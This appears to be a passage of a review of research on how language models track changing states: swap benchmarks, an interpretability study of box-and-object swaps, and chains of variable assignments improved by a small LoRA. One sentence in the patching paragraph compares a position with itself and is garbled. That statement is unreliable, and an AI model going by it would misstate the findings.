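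Two pretrained seven-billion-parameter models, a transformer and a hybrid with recurrent layers, had to choose the final state from five options. They scored about 90% on the easier version. On the version with swaps, they scored at chance at every length, starting from eight updates, even though the benchmark counted only the best result from six wordings of the sequences.

Recent commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, did well on the easier version but fell to chance on swaps when the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. These models can reason in writing before they answer, so their results are weak evidence of what a transformer can do in a single pass.

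*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) also reports that a language model usually reads a single event correctly but struggles to combine many of them.

### Swaps in plain English

Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, tested whether models can track swaps described in short English texts. In one task, one person holds an apple, another holds a banana and a third holds nothing, and they trade whatever is in their hands. When not prompted to reason in writing, Llama 3 70B was always right after one swap, but its accuracy fell to 58% after two and 38% after three, close to the one in three expected from guessing.

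GPT-4o did much better on a similar task, in which three people standing in a line changed places and the question was whether one was to the left or right of another. It scored at least 96% for every number of swaps from one to ten. The prompt didn't ask it to write out its reasoning, but it may not have worked out the answer in a single pass.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, examined the internals of four Gemma and Llama models as they handled one swap. In their example, Box R holds a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text swaps the items of Boxes R and S and asks what Box R contains. The model could update what it has stored about both boxes after the swap, or it could leave the original descriptions alone and, when asked about Box R, look up what the text first said about Box S.

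Their patching results support the lookup explanation. Information about the sock reached the answer directly from its original mention, without passing through an updated representation of Box R. Information about the boxes passed through the swap sentence. Patching the vector right after that sentence mainly affected the answer about the box named in the question. Patching the position just before the answer had a stronger effect for all three boxes than patching there.

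Oh and Demberg found that 38 of the 672 attention heads in Gemma-2-9B were enough to answer 89% of the questions. One group of these heads acts as a pointer. When the researchers made this group attend as it would in a text with the answer in the other position, the model shifted toward the object at that position in the original text, not the one named in the other text. This group therefore carried the object's location rather than the object itself.

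This kind of lookup could in principle handle any number of swaps. Suppose a text swaps Boxes R and S, then S and T, and asks about Box T. The model could work backwards from T to S to R, where it finds the rabbit. It could take one step per layer, or merge neighbouring swaps first and take fewer steps. A test with only one swap can't distinguish these two methods. Oh and Demberg also tried more boxes and an extra swap as a distraction, but they leave chains of several swaps to future work.

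Some evidence also suggests that pretrained models carry a state forward before the question arrives. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, studied open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They replaced the vectors for the last few items of an object-tracking text with vectors from another text. The tracked state moved with the vectors, although the model could still read the original text. This is hard to explain if the models gather everything from the original sentences, but it doesn't show whether they built the state by merging.

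The models also differ in age. Tang and colleagues studied models from 2023 and 2024. Bogdan and Lindsey found that several large models couldn't work out who does what in "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could. Newer models may therefore also bind objects to boxes differently.

### Chains of assignments

A model also has to compose steps to follow a chain of assignments. Given "M = lamp, R = M, T = R", it has to follow two references to find the value of T. In *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, Jin, Deng and Wang (2026) mixed several chains in one prompt and asked for the value at the end of one of them. Thirteen pretrained models reliably followed only 1.4 to 3.6 lines, counting the first. Extra layers barely helped, as a model with 64 layers and one with 32 both followed about 2.6 lines.

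Jin and colleagues then trained a small add-on, called a LoRA, at the input of one layer of Qwen3-8B and left the model's original weights unchanged. Accuracy on 24-line chains rose from 15.5% to 99%, and with longer training the model could follow 50 lines. The add-on changes each token's vector separately, so only the original attention heads could move information between lines.

With the add-on, each line picked up information from lines further and further above it. On 16-line chains, a probe could identify the chain for the first five lines after layer 16, the first nine after layer 20 and all 16 after layer 22. Over the same layers, the reach of attention grew from two lines above to seven. Blocking each line's attention to the line it referred to reduced accuracy to chance.

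The growing reach resembles merging, but Jin and colleagues distinguish it from doubling because the reach grew gradually and attention covered several overlapping lines. The model can't have followed one line per layer either, since it has 36 layers and could follow 50 lines. These chains are simpler than swaps because no variable changes its value. The add-on was also trained on the task, so the experiment shows what the pretrained layers can do with a little help from it. The original model could follow only two or three lines.
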